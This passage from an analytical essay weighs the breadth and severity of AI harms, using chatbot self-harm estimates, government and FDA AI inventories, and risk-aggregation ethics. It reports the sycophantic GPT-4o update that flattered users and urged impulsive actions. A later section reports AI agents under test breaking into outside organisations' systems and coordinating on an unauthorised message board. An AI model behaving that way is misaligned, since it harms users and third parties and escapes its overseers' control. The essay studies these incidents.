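If either trend is too small or too uncertain to determine, the case is "Unclassifiable". To allow for error, Mengesha and colleagues drew many random values around each estimate, assuming the harm figures could be off by a factor of two and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5. They gave "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%.

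Separating the two trends is a clear improvement on counting news reports, but neither trend comes from direct observation. The exposure estimate multiplies each week's number of American chatbot users, estimated at 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, by OpenAI's 0.15%. Because that share is held constant, the threefold rise in exposure reflects only a threefold rise in users. If the share in 2024 had been 0.30%, exposure would have been 8 million that year and would have grown by only half. There is no good reason to assume that early chatbot users were as likely to discuss suicide as the much larger group that followed.

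The 0.15% does not affect harm per exposure because it appears in both numbers and cancels out. The trend in harm per exposure depends on an assumed share of bad responses, which the researchers derived from OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT and applied to every chatbot. They used 60% until July 2025, 20% for August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. The 0.60 for 2024 is therefore an assumption. OpenAI's tests also used deliberately difficult conversations, so the true numbers of harmful responses may be far below 2.4 million and 4 million.

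Mengesha and colleagues reply to such objections that trends are more reliable than totals, since a constant error cancels out when comparing two years. Even if every share of bad responses were ten times too high, harm per exposure would still fall by 44%. This defence works only if the error is constant. The assumed fall from 20% to 8% has some support, because it is close to the 65% reduction that OpenAI estimated in real conversations. The fall from 60% to 8%, an 87% reduction, is more doubtful, because clinicians who compared the same two models for OpenAI, GPT-4o and the updated GPT-5, found 52% fewer undesired answers in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide.

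On the researchers' own assumptions, harmful conversations numbered about 31,000 a week in January 2024 and 29,000 in December 2025. The weekly total rose until July 2025 and then fell to slightly below its starting level, which a comparison of yearly totals doesn't show. If the clinicians' 52% is right and the share of bad responses fell only to 29%, the total in December 2025 was about 105,000 a week, more than three times the starting level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

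The evidence is better for driverless cars, because American regulators require companies to report certain crashes. The reports list 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven grew from 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to under 5.5. The mileage is partly guesswork, but companies had to record the crashes, and "Mitigating" gets a weight of 91%. No comparable reporting exists for harmful chatbot conversations, most of which are private.

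### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and exposed most ChatGPT users to the same flaw at once. The update made the model much more *sycophantic*, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that a single default personality could not suit all of them.

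The release began on Thursday 24 April and was complete the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it reduced the problem by changing the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users had the old model back by Tuesday, and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder (2025), a technology news site.

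Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction. That reaction was a poor guide for the same reason that Claude's users gave more approval to conversations that could mislead them. The update had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes weakened the signals that had limited sycophancy.

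Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. But after an outage, a company can usually tell which customers lost service and for how long. OpenAI published the dates of the update and the size of its user base, but did not estimate how many people the update harmed.

The user count does little to narrow the estimate of harm. If ChatGPT handled 2 billion messages a day that April (a guess based on the 2.6 billion it handled in June), users sent about 6 billion in the three days before the first fix. A harm rate of one in 10 million messages would mean 600 cases of harm, and one in 100,000 would mean 60,000. OpenAI published nothing that rules out either rate, or one well outside that range, so Mengesha and colleagues' rule calls for giving no estimate. Even a reliable count would need correcting, because GPT-4o sometimes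 flattered people before the update and continued to do so afterwards. The update is responsible only for the harm above that usual level.

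## Damage per contact, and what a count of critical deployments measures

The flawed GPT-4o update reached most of ChatGPT's users, but in nearly every case the model could only talk to them. A model that moves money, flags suspects or sets drug doses can do far more damage with one mistake, even if it has only a few users. The damage depends largely on the job people give the model and the safeguards they put around it. Governments and regulators publish lists of such jobs, but these lists count deployments and contain very little about the damage each one could do, so a long list doesn't necessarily mean great danger.

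### What makes a mistake costly

A model's output has more *authority* the more directly it determines what happens next. If a model suggests a wrong diagnosis to a doctor who has already examined the patient, the doctor may lose a minute, but if a clinic books treatment based on that suggestion, the patient may have an operation they didn't need. The 2025 AI memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for US federal agencies, similarly distinguishes output that serves as "a principal basis" for a decision from output that only contributes to one. Agencies use this distinction to defend particular tools. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a federal tool that generates leads for enforcement officers. The government says the leads are not the "primary basis" for action and that officers review them.

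Review helps only if the reviewer has a real chance of finding the mistake and the power to stop it. A hypothetical caseworker who must approve 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which is enough time to notice a missing name but not to investigate someone's income. A check before anyone acts on a recommendation mostly lowers the harm rate. A later check, such as a weekly audit of payments, lowers severity by stopping an error that has already begun to do damage.

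Speed makes late checks less useful. Suppose an assistant misreads an instruction and starts deleting 50 customer records a minute. If nobody notices for two hours, 6,000 records are gone. An employee making the same mistake at one record every two minutes would have deleted 60. Requiring a person's approval isn't always practical, since some systems are useful only because they are fast. OMB gives the example of an automatic safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm.

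Some damage can be reversed only for a limited time. An agency that wrongly cuts off a housing payment can pay the arrears a month later, but by then the landlord may have evicted the family. OMB tells agencies to offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal when AI contributes to a decision against them. An appeal limits this kind of damage only if it succeeds before the loss becomes permanent.

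The same error hurts some people much more than others. The Department of Veterans Affairs is developing a program to predict which veterans are likely to attempt suicide, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If the program misses someone at high risk, that person may not get help in time. A shop that uses similar statistics to predict which customers will cancel a subscription loses a little revenue when it misses one.

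Severity also rises with the number of people who depend on the system that the model controls. A wrong chlorine dose in a garden pool might give one family sore eyes, while the same mistake at a waterworks could make 100,000 people ill. An analyst can treat the waterworks dose as one contact that causes 100,000 illnesses, or treat the residents as 100,000 exposed people who suffer one illness each, and both methods give the right total. Multiplying 100,000 exposed people by a severity of 100,000 illnesses would count the same people twice and make the total 100,000 times too large.

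*Integration depth* describes how far a system acts on a model's output without a check and how much else depends on that system. It is a property of the deployment, so two organisations can run the same model at very different depths. Greater depth doesn't always mean greater severity. A spam filter acts on thousands of messages without anyone checking, but if it only moves them to another folder, its owner can usually undo a mistake in seconds.

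### New permissions for the same users

An organisation can raise the severity of a model's mistakes without adding users. In the invented example below, a firm gives an email assistant to 2,000 employees, who together use it 40,000 times a week. The assistant makes a serious mistake in one out of every 2,000 contacts, or 20 times a week. At first it only drafts emails, and employees catch nine out of ten mistakes. The firm later lets it send emails without review, and then lets it pay invoices.

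| What the assistant may do | Harmful contacts a week | Mean damage per harmful contact | Damage a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft emails for employees to review | 2 | £50 | £100 |
| Send emails without review | 20 | £50 | £1,000 |
| Send emails and pay invoices without review | 20 | £2,000 | £40,000 |

Ending the review multiplies the harm rate by ten, and letting the model pay invoices multiplies the severity by 40. Weekly damage therefore rises 400-fold, even though the model, the users and the number of contacts stay the same and a count of deployments would remain at one.

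This case fits what OMB's memo calls a "significant modification", an update to an AI application, or to the way people use it, that changes its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. An agency assessing the impact of a high-impact use must also plan to reassess it after such a modification. The rule is sensible, but an ordinary email assistant would probably never have had the first assessment, so somebody at the agency would have to realise that the new permissions had moved it into a different class.

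### The US federal inventory

American civilian agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026). Agencies classed 445 of them (12.3%) as "high-impact" (Brookings, *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*, 2026). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, so the inventory omits some of the uses with the gravest possible consequences.

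Each entry is a "use case", which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI in its work. An entry could therefore be a tool for one laboratory or a system that screens claims from the whole country. Agencies may report 20 common office uses collectively, such as drafting documents, writing code and summarising reports. They need to list each use only once, however many offices have it, so the tools with the most direct users add very little to the count. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, an OMB official said that more than three-quarters of major agencies have given at least one leading chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* is an exception because it includes estimates of how many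 licences the department holds for each common use.

Many of the inventory's 3,611 entries are not in operation: they include tools still in development, trials and tools that agencies have dropped. About 9% are retired, according to FedScoop. Brookings found that, where agencies gave a stage of development, nearly 60% of entries were pilots or at an earlier stage.

Growth in the count is just as hard to interpret. Government Executive reports a 105% increase over 2024 and Brookings reports 69%, because they use different 2024 totals (1,757 and roughly 2,130). NASA accounts for a large part of the rise whichever total is used. Its entries rose from 18 to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had begun reporting research uses it had previously left out, with no major change in actual use. Without NASA, the Brookings figure falls from 69% to about 51%.

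The count can also lag behind real growth. In August 2026, the FBI's head of AI said the bureau had 139 approved AI uses, compared with 50 in the inventory published that January, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The bureau said the additional uses would appear in the next annual inventory.

The high-impact label comes closer to measuring severity. It applies when AI output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. The VA has 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, and Government Executive reports that they range from a call-centre voicebot to automated security enforcement. A voicebot that misdirects a caller and a security system that wrongly locks someone out can both do harm, but there is no reason to think the harms are equal.

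The count of high-impact uses depends heavily on how officials interpret "principal basis". Agencies decided that 110 uses were not high-impact even though they fell into categories presumed to be, and many explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said that it is often hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis for a decision because most such systems inform a person who then decides. She thinks it would be much easier to establish whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

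The narrow definition has a practical effect. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 32 had lost their earlier classification as affecting rights or safety, while eight had become high-impact for the first time. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, and the downgraded uses included systems that sort threats for FBI field offices. If agents have no time for the threats that the software ranks near the bottom, the ranking in effect determines that nobody investigates them, even though agents may well read every threat near the top and make up their own minds. An agency could truthfully say that people make all the decisions about the threats they see, while still depending on the software to screen out the rest.

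Friedler's test would cover many more tools, including some whose output hardly matters. An agency with limited staff might then spend its time assessing trivial uses, which is presumably one reason for a higher threshold. A better compromise would be to ask how often officials depart from the AI's recommendation and what happens to the cases they never review. OMB's reporting form includes neither question.

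The form also has no field for the number of decisions a system contributes to or the number of people those decisions affect. Agencies must state whether a system has a fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm and whether people can appeal, but only for high-impact uses already in full operation. These are multiple-choice questions, so the answers don't show whether an office could keep working if it switched the AI off for a week. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses were missing some of the required risk-management information. When the FBI disclosed nine such uses in January 2026, it had not completed the risk requirements for any of them, according to FedScoop.

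FedScoop reports that a Justice Department entry names the data company Palantir as the vendor, classes the tool as generative AI, gives June 2025 as its start date and says it is for "integration and analysis of case information". From those details, a reader can't tell whether a mistake would inconvenience a clerk or mislead a prosecutor, or how many cases the tool handles.

OMB asks for the vendor's name but has no separate field for the model, so the inventory is a poor guide to how far a flaw in one model could spread. The FBI says it designs its tools to let it replace one model with another, so the model behind an entry could change while the entry stayed the same.

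Alarming descriptions can also make severity look greater than it is. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) points out that prison authorities have used statistics to assign security classifications for decades, although the methods are often biased and ineffective. Automatic control based on predictive models is also well established in nuclear plants. A new entry about prisoners or reactors might therefore describe a small change to an old method. Judging the added risk would require knowing what the AI can do that the earlier system couldn't.

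### The FDA's list of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of medical devices that use AI. IntuitionLabs (2026), a firm that sells software and advice to drug companies, counted 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives separate yearly counts that total 1,616, including 335 devices authorised in 2025, up from 235 in 2024.

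An entry records permission to sell a device, so a product that reads five million scans a year counts the same as one that no hospital has bought. Each entry gives the decision date, submission number, device, company, review panel and product code (Lenz, 2025, *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*). About 96% of the entries are for devices that went through the *510(k)* pathway, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A company that changes a device enough may need another clearance, so a single product line can account for several entries.

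The list is also late and incomplete. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* says that authorised devices without a published decision summary are added in a later update, and Lenz notes that the agency made no updates between September 2024 and July 2025. The FDA hopes a future version will identify devices that use large language models. For now, someone worried about a flaw in a particular language model can't use the list to find the devices that contain that model.

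Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the devices, or about three-quarters. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found few authorisations in many specialties that provide much of American medical care. AI mistakes may still do most of their damage outside radiology, because a radiologist often examines the same image as the software and can disagree with it. A doctor in another specialty who asks a general chatbot about a drug dose may have no such safeguard, and the chatbot isn't on the list.

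| | Federal inventory | FDA list |
|---|---|---|
| What one entry is | One use of AI at an agency | One authorisation to sell a device |
| Decisions made | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| People affected | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Reliance on the output | Only whether the agency considers the use high-impact | Not recorded |
| Fallback if the AI fails | A multiple-choice answer about a fail-safe, for deployed high-impact uses | Not recorded |

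Both lists are more useful as directories than as measurements. An inspector could use them to choose which agencies and manufacturers to ask for the missing numbers. The Energy Department's licence estimates suggest that at least some agencies could report those numbers without much difficulty.

### Patients who never used the algorithm

Indirect exposure can be very wide even when a system has few users. The best-known measurement comes from American healthcare, where hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help with complex illnesses. Staff see a risk score for each patient, but the patients never use the software.

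*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used commercial algorithm of this type. The algorithm affected millions of patients, and the paper cites industry estimates that similar tools covered about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital studied, the software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were in the top 3%. Patients above the 55th percentile were referred to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

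The scores were biased because the algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care and used it as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so hospitals and insurers spent less on them than on equally ill white patients, and the algorithm therefore gave them lower scores. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 against 3.8.

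Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%, giving them 288 more of every 1,000 places. Both percentages are of the patients the algorithm selected, a much smaller group than all Black patients, although the abstract could be read as saying that almost half of all Black patients should have received extra help.

Doctors corrected only a small part of the bias when they decided whom to enrol, and changing what the algorithm predicted would have corrected much more. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of noticing that a score means something different for Black patients in general.

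The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. This version reduced the bias by 84%, measured by the excess chronic conditions among Black patients with the same scores as White patients. New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, which owns the manufacturer, and demanded that it show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

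This is far better evidence than either federal list provides, because the researchers could compare scores with patients' actual health. It is still an incomplete measure of severity, because Obermeyer and colleagues showed that the software passed over sicker patients, but not how many went to hospital or died because they missed a place. The 84% reduction came from a test on existing records, so it doesn't show how much patients gained either.

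### Damage without users

A model can also do damage when it has no users. AI companies test *agents*, models that carry out long series of actions by themselves, and some of those tests have affected outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

OpenAI published a technical report on the attack, and the outside groups METR and Redwood Research also investigated it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations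 during tests.

The breaches reached four organisations in total, a very narrow exposure compared with that of a popular chatbot. But the victims were real companies or institutions outside the tests. Even if an intruder steals nothing, the victim has to find out what the intruder reached and whether the systems are safe to use again. If other developers rely on the victim company, the consequences could also spread to its customers.

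An estimate of relevant exposure that starts from a user count would be zero for these incidents. Neither federal list would cover them, because a company's internal test is neither an agency's use of AI nor an authorised medical device.

One objection is that misconfigured tests reveal little about ordinary deployment. Companies that test hacking ability give agents difficult hacking tasks, sometimes without the safeguards that customers get, and rely on isolation to protect everyone else. If the isolation fails, an agent may attack a real system during a task that its developers meant to be harmless. Most customers don't ask agents to do such tasks. A company could also repair the test environment without changing the model.

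This is a good argument against using the breaches to estimate a harm rate. Dividing the four breached organisations by the number of tests would not give the chance that a customer's coding assistant will attack someone. The argument is weaker on severity, because the agents showed that they could get into real organisations' systems when they had the opportunity. Axios also reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

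The investigation of the OpenAI agents was independent but brief, with three investigators spending a total of six days at the company. OpenAI controlled what they could publish, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what their report notes. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did in this incident. Predicting how similar agents would behave for customers would require records from ordinary use, including what permissions customers granted and how often an agent went beyond them.

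## How breadth and severity combine into total harm

Anyone who wants to compare a flaw in a popular chatbot with a flaw in a hospital's dosing tool needs a figure that depends on both breadth and severity. The usual choice is expected harm:

expected harm = contacts × harm rate × mean severity

Contacts are a count per period, such as conversations per year, and the harm rate is a unitless share between 0 and 1. Mean severity is the damage per harmful contact, measured in pounds for example, so the result is damage per period, such as pounds per year.

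The mean severity must cover harmful contacts only. If an analyst averages damage over all contacts, most of which are harmless, the average already includes the harm rate, and multiplying by that rate would make the total far too small. The formula also works with exposed people in place of contacts, as long as the harm rate is the share of them harmed in the period and the severity is the mean damage per harmed person.

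### Two systems with the same average

Suppose Product A is a chatbot with 1 billion users, and it harms 1 in 100,000 of them each year. System B runs 20 control rooms, each supplying power to 500,000 people. Each room has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a failure that harms everyone who depends on it. Each person harmed by either system suffers one unit of damage. These figures are all invented.

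| | Product A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Headline count | 1 billion users | 20 control rooms |
| People exposed | 1 billion | 10 million |
| One person's yearly chance of harm | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm a year | 10,000 units | 10,000 units |
| Standard deviation | About 100 units | About 70,700 units |
| Chance of a year without harm | Practically zero | About 98% |

The *standard deviation* measures how much yearly totals typically differ from the average. If failures are independent, Product A's standard deviation is about the square root of 10,000, or 100 units, so about 95% of its yearly totals fall between 9,800 and 10,200 units. Failures that share a cause are often not independent.

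System B's damage in a single year is never close to its yearly average. The chance that none of the 20 rooms fails in a year is 0.999²⁰, or about 98%. In nearly all the other years, exactly one room fails and the damage is 500,000 units. Two or more rooms fail in about one year in 5,300.

The average would be a good guide to the cost of damage over thousands of years, but it can be badly misleading over shorter periods. An insurer that set aside 10,000 units a year for System B would have 100,000 after a decade, and a single failure would cost 500,000. The equal totals also don't show that a person who depends on a control room faces 100 times the risk a chatbot user does.

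Past experience is a poor guide to System B as well. System B has an 82% chance of going ten years without a room failing, while Product A does about 100,000 units of damage in that time. An inspector who compared those two records would probably conclude that only Product A was dangerous. Even if each room's true chance of failure were 1.5% a year, 15 times the assumed figure, about one decade in 20 would pass without a failure.

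Expected harm can't be predicted from the number of users or control rooms alone. Product A has 50 million times as many users as System B has control rooms, yet their expected harm is equal. If Product A's maker cut the harm rate by nine-tenths, its expected harm would fall to 1,000 units with no change in the number of users. If each of System B's control rooms supplied 5 million people instead of 500,000, its expected harm would rise to 100,000 units, but there would still be 20 deployments.

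Severity is the same for everyone in this example, but real damage varies, and a few very bad cases can dominate the mean. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 harmful contacts cost £1 and one costs £10,000. The mean is about £11. An analyst who investigates 100 harmful contacts has a 90% chance of finding only £1 losses, and would then underestimate expected harm by a factor of 11. The rates that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for their chatbots count users or conversations and don't measure the damage to each person.

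The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it a serious mistake to treat a very small harm rate as zero. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less, even though each of many components has a one-in-a-million chance each day of causing a catastrophe. With 100 reactors and 1,000 such components in each (numbers chosen for illustration), the engineers would run the risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of a catastrophe by then would be about 63%.

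### Many people at a small risk

Epidemiologists often find that people at low risk account for most cases of a disease. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985) illustrates this with data on Down's syndrome, which is more common among the babies of older mothers.

| Mother's age | Cases per 1,000 births | Share of all births | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.7 | 78% | 51% |
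| 30–39 | 1.9 | 21% | 36% |
| 40 and over | 14.2 | 1% | 13% |

The chance for a mother aged 40 or over was about 20 times that for a mother under 30, but the younger group had 78 times as many births, so it had far more cases. In general, the low-risk group produces more cases whenever the ratio of the group sizes is greater than the ratio of the risks. Product A and System B would produce the same number of cases, since Product A has 100 times as many exposed people at a hundredth of the risk.

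Later studies have found the same pattern in other diseases. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues analysed 29 years of records and found that most future dementia cases would come from people at normal risk. Most people at high risk did not develop dementia in that time. *Distribution of Major Health Risks*, an analysis of worldwide data, reports a similar result for heart disease, stroke and some infections.

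The pattern is common but not universal. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, which compares ways to reduce smoking, points out that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient when many cases arise in that group. Harm from chatbots could follow either pattern. If it is spread thinly over ordinary users, extra protection for users who seem vulnerable will miss most of it. If it is concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, as the Claude data on relationships and software suggest it may be, a narrow safeguard could prevent much of it while affecting few people.

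Most people covered by a universal safeguard would have been fine without it, so each gains very little on average, and even a slight side effect can outweigh the benefit. Rose's example is a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The drug seems to have killed more people than it saved, although fatal complications occurred at a rate of only about 1 in 1,000 a year. Similarly, a filter that prevented all 10,000 units of harm from Product A would do more harm than good if it caused 20,000 units a year by doing one unit of damage to 1 in 50,000 users, for instance by blocking urgent medical advice.

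Universal exposure also makes a cause hard to find. Rose observed that if everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers comparing patients with healthy people would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only people's susceptibility would differ. If all of a chatbot's users have the same flawed model, comparing the users it harmed with the rest will mostly show what made some people vulnerable. To find the flaw, researchers would need to compare the chatbot's users with people who use another model, or compare rates of harm before and after an update.

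### Adding different kinds of harm

Rose could simply count cases because they were all of one kind. Adding headaches to deaths requires a common unit, which in public health is usually the *disability-adjusted life year* (DALY), or one lost year of healthy life. A death adds one DALY for each year the person would otherwise have lived. An illness adds the number of years it lasts multiplied by a *disability weight*, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease study bases its weights on surveys in which respondents compare descriptions of two people's health problems and choose the healthier person.

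Suppose, with invented values, that a mild headache has a weight of 0.04 and that a young adult who dies loses 50 years of life. A headache that lasts a day adds 0.04 × 1/365, or about 0.00011 DALYs, so about 456,000 such headaches equal the death. If the weight were 0.02, the number would be about 912,000. The number depends on the weight, but for any weight above zero, some number of headaches equals a death.

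Disability weights come from surveys about health, so they don't cover harms such as a wrongly refused loan or a friendship that ended on a chatbot's advice. An analyst who wanted to add these harms to injuries would have to choose their weights, and that choice could determine which of two systems looked more harmful.

### Large accidents and frequency-number curves

Engineers who assess chemical plants and similar hazards use more than a single average to measure risk. Nicholls (2020) distinguishes *individual risk*, the total risk to one specified person, from *societal risk*, which depends on both how often accidents happen and how many people they affect. Primatech's *Understanding risk tolerance criteria* gives the example of two operators working in the same place. Each operator's individual risk is the same whether or not the other is there, but the risk to the group is greater with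 both present because one accident could kill them both.

The standard way to show societal risk is a *frequency-number curve*, or FN curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows how many accidents a year are expected to kill *N* or more people. A filing with the Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department contains such curves for a waste treatment plant. The chart has three zones, where a risk is acceptable, is unacceptable, or must be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable".

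The filing also gives the average number of deaths a year, called the *potential loss of life*. It is 6.42 millionths (about one death every 156,000 years) without some proposed developments and 8.48 millionths (about one every 118,000 years) with them, an increase of about a third. Only the curves show whether the increase comes from accidents that might kill one person or from accidents that might kill a hundred.

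Product A and System B would have very different curves, even if every unit of harm were a death. Product A would have 10,000 accidents a year that kill one person each, so its curve would start at 10,000 and drop to zero for two or more deaths. System B's curve would start at 0.02 accidents a year and stay at that level up to 500,000 deaths. Both curves give the same average of 10,000 deaths a year, because 10,000 × 1 equals 0.02 × 500,000.

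Nicholls explains that the acceptable frequency of an accident falls as the possible number of deaths rises. People disagree about how steeply it should fall. If an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare, a death counts the same in a large accident as in a small one. Some authorities have required a steeper fall, which gives a death in a large accident more weight. The Netherlands, for example, has used a limit under which an accident ten times as large must be 100 times as rare.

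Supporters of the extra weight can cite Risktec's *Societal risk criteria*, which says that society tends to be more concerned about several deaths in one event, and that some companies never recover from such an accident. A disaster can also overwhelm hospitals and destroy whole communities, so 500 deaths in one town may do more damage than 500 deaths spread across a country.

The main argument against extra weight is that it can cost lives. Suppose a regulator can afford to prevent only one of two accidents. One kills 100 people and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, for an average of 0.1 deaths. The other kills one person and has a 1 in 5 chance, for an average of 0.2 deaths. If the regulator squares the number of deaths before multiplying by the chance, the large accident scores 10 and the small one 0.2. The regulator would prevent the large accident, and on average one more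 person would die every ten years. (These figures are invented.)

Even a slight preference for avoiding large accidents greatly changes the comparison when accident sizes differ as much as those of Product A and System B. Raising the number of deaths in each accident to the power of 1.2 would make System B about 14 times as bad as Product A, while squaring it would make System B 500,000 times as bad. It is hard to see what evidence could show which power is correct.

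A more careful approach would separate facts about harm from moral preferences about large accidents. If a power failure hurts each person more when it affects half a million people at once, because nobody nearby can help, the estimate of mean severity should be higher. An analyst who makes that correction and then adds a general penalty for large accidents may count the same damage twice. Any remaining penalty needs a moral defence, and public concern alone is a weak one. Charles Sturt University's *Societal fatality risk levels* points out that air show accidents that killed people on the ground caused an outcry, although the total risk from all aircraft crashes is ten times greater.

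Most of the American curves in the same teaching material come from records of actual accidents, but the one for nuclear plants comes from calculation, because the United States has had no nuclear accident that killed 100 or more people. A curve for a system like System B would usually have to come from calculation too, and it would be only as reliable as its assumptions about how control rooms fail.

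### Whether small harms add up to a grave one

Product A and System B do the same damage to each person they harm, so choosing between them doesn't require comparing a mild harm with a grave one. A company might have to make that harder comparison if it could fix only one of two flaws, one that would give ten million people a mild headache for a day and another that would kill one young adult. Adding up DALYs, with the invented weight of 0.04, makes the headaches about 22 times as bad as the death. Many people think this is plainly wrong, but philosophers disagree about why, and about whether it is wrong at all.

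The best-known case against adding up harms across people comes from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Jones, who works at a television station, is trapped under electrical equipment that has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. If they wait an hour for the match to end, his injury will get no worse, but the shocks will continue. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him at once, no matter how many people are watching.

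His reason comes from *contractualism*, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Each objection must come from an individual. Jones has a much stronger objection to an hour of painful shocks than any one viewer has to missing part of a match, and the viewers can't combine their objections into a stronger one. On this view, ten million headaches can't outweigh a death either.

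Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes Scanlon's passage about Jones and doubts that it reflects commonly held moral convictions. Scanlon has also become less confident in his theory. Scanlon (2025), in *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, says that developing a specific moral theory from the idea that people should be able to justify their actions to others was one of two contributions of his that "may well have been mistakes". In saying this, he does not retract his judgement about Jones, which someone could accept without the theory.

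Parfit objects that refusing to add up small harms can leave everyone worse off. *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) summarises his argument, which starts from the claim that it is better to give one person an extra year of life than to give any number of others an extra minute. Suppose a million people face this choice a million times, and each of them is once the person who could gain a year. If they choose the year every time, each person gains one year but gives up 999,999 minutes, or about 1.9 years, and so dies about 11 months earlier than if they had always chosen the minutes.

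This argument is powerful for policies but weaker for a single emergency. If the choice arises only once, the people who give up a minute will never have a turn to receive the year. A company's rule for deciding which flaws to fix first applies to thousands of decisions, so the choice does recur. But the argument also depends on different people having the most to lose at different times. If the same vulnerable users always have the most at stake, the gains and losses won't even out.

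Parfit describes a case about harms too small to notice. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, each of 1,000 torturers has his own victim and turns a switch 1,000 times. This puts the victim in severe pain, although the victim can't feel the difference any single turn makes. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns each of the 1,000 victims' switches once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concludes that each of these "Harmless Torturers" acts just as wrongly as before.

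The case shows that a harm can matter even when it is too small to notice by itself. It doesn't show that ten million headaches can outweigh a death, because every one of the torturers' victims ends up in agony. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, contrasts the torturers with people he calls the Inflictors. Each of 1,000 Inflictors gives a barely noticeable shock to 1,000 people, and no two Inflictors share a victim, so a million people feel one tiny shock each. McMahan argues that this is less seriously wrong than what the Harmless Torturers do, even though the total pain is the same. He finds it hard to believe that the two would be equally wrong even if each Inflictor had 5,000 victims.

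Someone who gets 1,000 slightly misleading answers from a chatbot may end up with a seriously distorted view of the world, while 1,000 people who get one such answer each may hardly be affected. The number of harmful contacts is the same in both cases. McMahan also thinks it makes no difference whether the rest of a victim's suffering comes from other people or from natural causes. If he is right, a chatbot that makes a desperate person feel slightly worse does something more serious than one that slightly upsets someone who is otherwise well, even if the chatbot didn't cause the desperation.

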